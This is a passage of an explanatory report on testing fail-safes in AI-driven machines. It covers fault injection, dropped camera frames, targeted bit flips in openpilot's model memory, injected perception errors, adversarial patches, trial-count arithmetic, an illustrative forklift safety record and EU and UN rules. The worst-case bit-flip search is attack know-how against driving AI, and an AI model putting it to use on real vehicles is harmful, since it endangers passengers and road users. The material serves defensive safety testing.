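| Computer | Flips bits in the processor, stops a program or cuts the power | A hardware fault, a crash, a flat battery |
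| Network | Drops, delays or corrupts messages | A lost radio link, an overloaded service |

At the computer level, *Safe-NEureka* (2026) reports tests of an AI chip for satellites, with 100,000 simulated faults per scenario. A fault could have no effect, trigger a correction, hang the chip or put a wrong result into memory. Without the chip's built-in redundancy, between 6.5 and 7.6 percent of faults produced a wrong result. A watchdog can catch a hang, but a wrong result is a silent failure, so a test that counted only crashes would miss the more dangerous outcome.

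The robot-testing tool in *Failing Gracefully* (2026) covers loose joints, drifting sensors, weak batteries and complete power loss. Power loss should be tested separately because many fallbacks also need power.

At the network level, testers can place a small program between a sensor and the software that reads it. In *ROS Help Desk* (2025), such a program withholds, delays or alters a robot's sensor messages, and a separate script kills one of the robot's programs. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that some operators of online services inject controlled faults into systems that customers are using, a practice called chaos engineering. This tests the real system under real load. It is reasonable when a failed test slows a web page and engineers can end the test at once, but not when a failed test stops a robotaxi with passengers on a highway.

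### What happens when a camera drops frames

In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on a small computer that could fit in a vehicle, while a simulator supplied the camera images and carried out the software's commands. This method, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, captures delays in the real computer that a pure simulation can miss. They then dropped a growing share of the camera frames. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car completed its maneuver.

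| Frames lost | Following another vehicle | Sharp turn | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6 | 100 | 97.1 |
| 2% | 99.6 | 99.6 | 87.5 |
| 5% | 97.9 | 96.3 | 73.8 |
| 10% | 94.2 | 88.8 | 54.6 |

The software processed ten images a second from each camera, so a 10 percent loss meant losing about one image a second. This barely affected a car following another vehicle, but nearly half the attempts to overtake failed. A monitor with one fixed limit for lost images would be too strict for following or too lenient for overtaking. It might be better to let the car keep following at a 5 percent loss but prevent it from starting to overtake at a 2 percent loss. The figures measure lost function rather than danger, because a car that gave up overtaking and stopped safely would presumably also count as a failure.

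Preparing such tests by hand is slow, so Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to write them and estimate that it cuts preparation time by a factor of 72. After training, 96 percent of its tests for this driving software compiled, compared with 68 percent from an untrained model. But the worst case looked milder in its tests. With 10 percent of frames lost, the car completed 62.3 percent of overtaking runs, compared with 54.6 percent in tests that engineers had prepared. Generated tests seem useful for covering many combinations quickly, but engineers should check by hand any that a safety claim depends on.

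### Random faults and worst-case faults

The choice of which faults to inject can determine a test's result. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested openpilot, a driver-assistance system, by flipping two bits in its model's memory. There are more than 53 billion possible pairs. They ran 400 one-minute simulations for each method of choosing which bits to flip and when.

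When the team flipped random bits at random times, the car got dangerously close to the vehicle ahead in 0.5 percent of runs and left its lane in 1 percent, almost the same as with no fault. The team then searched for the bits that would change the car's path most, and flipped them when the car was already vulnerable, such as when it was close to the vehicle ahead. With these targeted flips, the car got dangerously close in 42 percent of runs and left its lane in 76 percent.

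Random faults are the right choice for estimating how often a fault leads to harm, but a team that tried only these might conclude that memory errors are harmless. Testing with faults found by searching for the worst case shows whether the fail-safe works when a fault does lead to harm, though not how rarely such errors occur.

These tests also show that a fail-safe has little time to act. When the faults were found by search and well timed, danger arose after 3.6 seconds on average, and after 1.3 seconds when the fault steered the car to the right. Drivers in the takeover studies needed an average of 2.7 seconds just to begin responding. A machine fallback could act sooner. Standard error-correcting memory can detect a double bit flip, though it can't repair one, and that detection could trigger the switch to the fallback. The team leaves such protections for future work.

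Testers can also change what the AI component reports without reproducing the cause of the error. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) did this in 9,661 simulated crossings of an intersection without traffic lights and compared them with 8,695 ordinary crossings. False information roughly tripled the odds of a collision. Hiding a vehicle from the car raised the odds about fivefold, and late information raised them by 80 percent.

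The method suits silent failures because it gives the rest of the car a wrong answer in the usual form. Rotating the perceived positions of other vehicles by 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, while rotating them to the left had no clear effect. Hiding or inventing the third vehicle in the cross traffic lowered the odds to about a quarter of normal. The team tested only one intersection and attributes such differences to its layout and traffic, so a different intersection could easily reverse them.

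Safety layers also need to be tested in several combinations. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), safety layers prevented 19 to 100 percent of accidents, depending on which layers were active and which fault the testers injected. Testing each layer alone shows what it contributes, and testing them together can expose conflicts, such as two layers sending contradictory commands to the brakes.

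### Deciding whether the system passed

Whether a system completes its task is a poor test of its safety. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into simulated robots doing six handling tasks, and in 82 runs the robot finished its task despite breaking a safety rule. One fault makes a robot arm let go of an object before the receiver is ready. If the object still ends up in the right place, a test that checked only its final position would pass the robot.

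The tester also has to confirm that the fault took effect, because a fault that never reached the system looks the same as one the system survived. Tian and colleagues tested all 74 suitable combinations of task, control model and fault, but obtained valid evidence for only 63.

An alarm can also come too late for recovery. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues let their simulated robots carry on, every monitor raised its alarm too late in more than half of the runs that allowed the comparison. A test log should therefore record when the fault took effect, when the alarm came, when the fallback took control, what state the machine reached and which safety rules it broke on the way.

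### The installed system and its people

Simulations and bench tests leave out parts of the real machine, such as the wheel slip and motor delays missing from the delivery robot's first simulation. The Fraunhofer catalog therefore requires a full test after installation and before the system goes into service. According to Poretschkin and colleagues, testers must present the system with every relevant trigger they have identified, and the system must detect each one and respond correctly. The test must cover both the safety functions and the links between them.

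Testers of a mobile robot could unplug a camera, cover its lens, stop the model's program, block the radio link and pull the main fuse, repeating each test at several speeds and with several loads. They can use dummies and soft barriers in place of people and walls.

If the fallback is a person, the equivalent test is a drill with the AI switched off. It should measure how long people take to notice the outage, how much work they can do by hand and how many mistakes they make. Suppose a warehouse moves 100 pallets an hour with driverless trucks. If staff can move only 40 in a one-hour drill, an eight-hour outage would leave 480 pallets waiting. The managers can then hire more drivers, agree on which deliveries come first or knowingly accept the delay. A drill at the UK's air-traffic control company would have shown how far manual entry of flight plans fell short.

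Drills should involve the people on an ordinary shift, not the most experienced staff. The first drill can be announced and held at a quiet time, but later ones should include a busy period, since the UK failure happened on a public holiday. Each drill should end with switching the AI back on, because the restart can fail too.

### How often to test a backup

The earlier calculation for standby channels, in which a hidden fault lasts half a test interval on average, has a general form. If hidden faults occur at a rate of λ per hour and engineers test every *T* hours, the backup is out of action for a fraction of the time equal to about:

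U = λT / 2

If a backup fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours, it is unavailable about 4.4 percent of the time when tested once a year (every 8,760 hours) and about 0.37 percent when tested once a month (every 730 hours). If the AI component fails once in 10,000 hours, it will fail while the backup is unavailable about once in 230,000 hours with yearly tests and once in 2.7 million hours with monthly tests.

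The formula assumes that every test finds every fault. If a quick monthly check finds 80 percent of faults and only a yearly inspection finds the rest, the backup is unavailable about 1.2 percent of the time. Three-quarters of that time comes from the 20 percent of faults that the monthly check misses. A monthly test of a standby computer has this weakness if it never makes the computer move the brakes.

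Testing a backup too often can make it less available. If each test takes the backup out of service for an hour while the machine keeps working, daily tests make it unavailable 4.2 percent of the time, which is nearly as bad as testing once a year. The best interval in this example is about 19 days. Parking the machine during each test avoids this problem.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a fail-safe fails in a fraction *p* of the cases where the system needs it. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, a team needs enough trials that a worse fail-safe would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

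(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives *n* ≈ 3,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed is three divided by the claimed failure rate, so a claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials. At five minutes per trial on a real machine, 3,000 trials take 250 hours.

If one trial fails by chance, the team needs about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim. If the engineers find the cause and change the design, they should, strictly speaking, restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system. Restarting requires a lot more testing, which gives teams a reason to explain failures away as faults in the test equipment.

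The trials must also resemble the failures that will happen in use. Three thousand stops with an empty truck on a dry floor are evidence only about those conditions. The openpilot tests show the same problem with faults, because a team could flip random bits thousands of times and rarely hit a pair that matters.

### The Fraunhofer catalog

Other people can make little use of test results that aren't tied to a particular failure and response. The Fraunhofer catalog, which Poretschkin and colleagues published in German in 2021 and in English in 2023, has one of the more detailed methods for linking them. Developers first rate how much protection the system needs. The rating is high if a malfunction could injure someone or cause very high financial damage, and medium if it could cause only high financial damage. Systems with a low rating can usually skip the functional-safety part.

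For the rest, developers set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, which covers the type and severity of injuries, the number of people affected, the costs and the probability. They then draw up a table that pairs every detection mechanism with a response. A fault-tolerant response suits a brief failure with manageable risk, while a fail-safe response suits the loss of the whole function. In the catalog's example, a car's estimate of an object's position becomes very uncertain. The car can ignore the reading for a moment if the object was last detected far enough away for the car's speed. Otherwise, it should brake.

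For each fail-safe response, the developers document:

- the trigger and the longest acceptable response time;
- the safe state and how reliably the system must reach it;
- the greatest damage that is acceptable on the way there;
- a justification of the response, including the alternatives they considered if it could cause harm itself;
- the tests and their results.

Once the system is in service, its operators log accidents and analyze their causes. If the system no longer meets its limits, they change the safety measures or the AI component.

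The catalog also requires evidence that safeguards which back each other up "only correlate weakly", so that the risk of their failing together remains manageable. It gives no number for "weakly", and a correlation that is acceptable between mediocre safeguards can be too high for excellent ones. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss the same failure 1 percent of the time, and a correlation of 0.1 raises this to 1.9 percent. If each misses only 1 in 1,000, the same correlation raises the joint rate about a hundredfold, as it did for the backup channels.

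The catalog leaves some dangers to other standards, including hardware faults unrelated to the AI component. It also excludes accidents in which the AI works correctly, such as when a car detects a person who has stepped out too close for it to stop.

### A finished record for a forklift

The record below describes an imaginary driverless forklift, using the catalog's headings and a few additional ones. The forklift carries pallets at up to 2 meters per second in a warehouse where people also walk. Cameras and a learned model guide it. A laser scanner and a safety controller, neither of which uses AI, can stop it. All the figures and events are illustrative.

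| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Forklift type F, vision model 4.2, safety controller 1.7 |
| Failure covered | The vision system gives no output, or its images are dark, covered or frozen |
| Failure not covered | The vision system works but misses a person or a pallet (separate record) |
| Hazard | The truck keeps moving and hits a person or a rack |
| Detection | A watchdog in the safety controller, and a check of image brightness and changes between images |
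| Trigger | No answer for 0.2 seconds, or bad images for 0.5 seconds |
| Type of response | Fail-safe |
| Response | The safety controller blocks the AI component's commands, follows the stored path using wheel sensors and brakes at 1 meter per second squared |
| Response time | Braking begins within 0.6 seconds of the failure, and the truck stops within 3.2 meters |
| Safe state | Truck stationary, parking brake on, forks held at their present height, drive power off, warning light on, until a trained worker resets it |
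| Required reliability | At most 2 failed stops per 1,000 vision failures |
| Greatest acceptable damage | No injury, and up to €2,000 of damaged goods |
| Justification | Braking twice as hard would save 1 meter but could throw the load. Driving on with the laser scanner alone could hit goods that stick out above its beam. |
| Overlapping safeguard | The laser scanner brakes hard if anything is in the truck's path. It has its own sensor and electronics but uses the same brakes. |
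| Bench tests | 3,000 vision failures with the real controller and a simulated truck: no failed stops |
| Tests on the installed truck | 120 vision failures, with empty and full loads, on dry and wet floors: no failed stops, longest stop 3.1 meters |
| Repeat tests | One stop before work each day, and the full set after any change to the model, controller, brakes or tires |
| Accident log | March 3: dust on the lens. The truck stopped in 2.9 meters with no injury and blocked aisle 4 for 25 minutes. Staff now clean the lenses daily instead of weekly. |
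| Responsible person | Name, date and signature |

A reviewer can check much of this by hand. The truck travels 1.2 meters in the 0.6 seconds before braking and another 2 meters while braking, which adds up to the 3.2 meters in the record.

The bench tests support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percent, for a controller in working order. The reliability figure must also include the chance that the controller has already broken unnoticed. If it breaks this way once in 100,000 hours, these faults add only about 0.01 percentage points with daily tests, which keeps the total well below the limit of 0.2 percent. With monthly tests, they would add 0.37 percentage points and exceed the limit by themselves.

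The record also shows two weak points. The 120 trials on the real truck alone would support a claim of only about 1 failure in 40, so the stronger claim depends on the simulated truck behaving like the real one. And if the brakes fail, neither the safety controller nor the laser scanner can stop the truck. The brakes therefore need their own record, and springs that apply them when power is lost.

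### What a document can show

A good record shows that somebody considered a particular failure, chose a response and tested a particular version. It lets an outsider repeat the tests, find errors in the arithmetic and notice shared parts that the designers overlooked. After an accident, investigators can use it to find out which assumption was wrong.

Documentation can't cover a failure that nobody thought of. An empty accident log may mean that no accidents happened or that nobody recorded them. A record can also describe a design that differs from the machine, as happened with the UK's flight-planning system and its handling of duplicate waypoint codes. An inspector could have exposed that fault in seconds by running a flight plan with duplicate codes, but would have found nothing wrong by reading only the design document.

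A long file can also create false confidence. For the forklift, I would look first at the log of daily stops, because it records the machine in its present condition.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults inside the system and in its surroundings. Providers may achieve this with redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans, but the law doesn't require a fail-safe in every system.

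Annex IV lists what a provider's technical file must contain, including descriptions of the risk management system, testing methods and robustness metrics, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. It has no heading for fail-safes, but the forklift record would cover several of the required items. An amending law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps Annex IV as the minimum content but lets smaller companies use a simplified form.

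Both duties start on the same dates as Article 14, in December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A medical device sold in July 2028 could stay in use for years without an Annex IV file, unless regulators treat an update to its model as a significant change.

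The amendment also clarifies that AI used only to improve efficiency or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. By that test, the forklift's vision system would be a safety component, but software that plans the forklift's most efficient route probably would not.

Even so, Article 15 and Annex IV, like Article 14, will not bind the forklift's maker directly. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the equivalent requirements due in machinery law by August 2028 will also cover quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should then need only one conformity assessment for the machine and its AI.

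The new machinery regulation still applies from January 20, 2027, according to Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*. A forklift sold that spring must meet the general rules for safe machines, but perhaps not yet the AI-specific ones. Its maker would still be wise to keep a record like the one above, since reconstructing old tests in 2028 would be much harder than writing them down now.

### Safety cases and reports under the UN rules

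UN Regulation No. 185 relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the regulation requires manufacturers to show that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent human driver. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The vehicle must also store data about its automated driving, which investigators can compare with the manufacturer's account.

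| | EU AI Act, Article 15 and Annex IV | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prepare for failure | Resilience to faults, possibly through a backup or fail-safe plan | A mitigated risk condition when the trip can't safely continue |
| Main document | A technical file with listed contents | A safety case and a safety management system |
| Evidence | Test methods and signed reports | Simulation, track and road tests, then monitoring in service |
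| Earliest application | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | End of January 2027 |

A list of contents is easier to check than a safety case, because an official can easily see that a test report is missing. But a file can contain every item on the list without explaining why the tests are sufficient. A safety case has to include that explanation, and judging it takes an official with enough expertise to find flaws in a well-written argument. For a fail-safe, the safety case still seems better, because so much depends on assumptions about which failures can occur together. It works best when supported by records like the forklift's.

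In-service monitoring could correct a mistaken safety case if the reports include the right events. The draft guidance of May 2026 contains reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. There is no duty to report stops in unsafe places, and SAE pointed out in April 2026 that conflicts with other road users during the maneuver also go unreported if the vehicle eventually reaches a mitigated risk condition.

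Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 such stops in a year. Five vehicles never reach the condition, 40 stop in dangerous places, and another 20 nearly hit someone on the way. Under SAE's reading, the manufacturer would have to report only the five, a failure rate of 0.5 percent, although 6.5 percent of the stops went badly. Some of the other 60 might have to be reported for another reason, such as a collision, but most would not be recorded outside the company. The manufacturer can still log where every vehicle stopped, how long it stayed there and how close it came to anyone, and use that data to correct its safety case.
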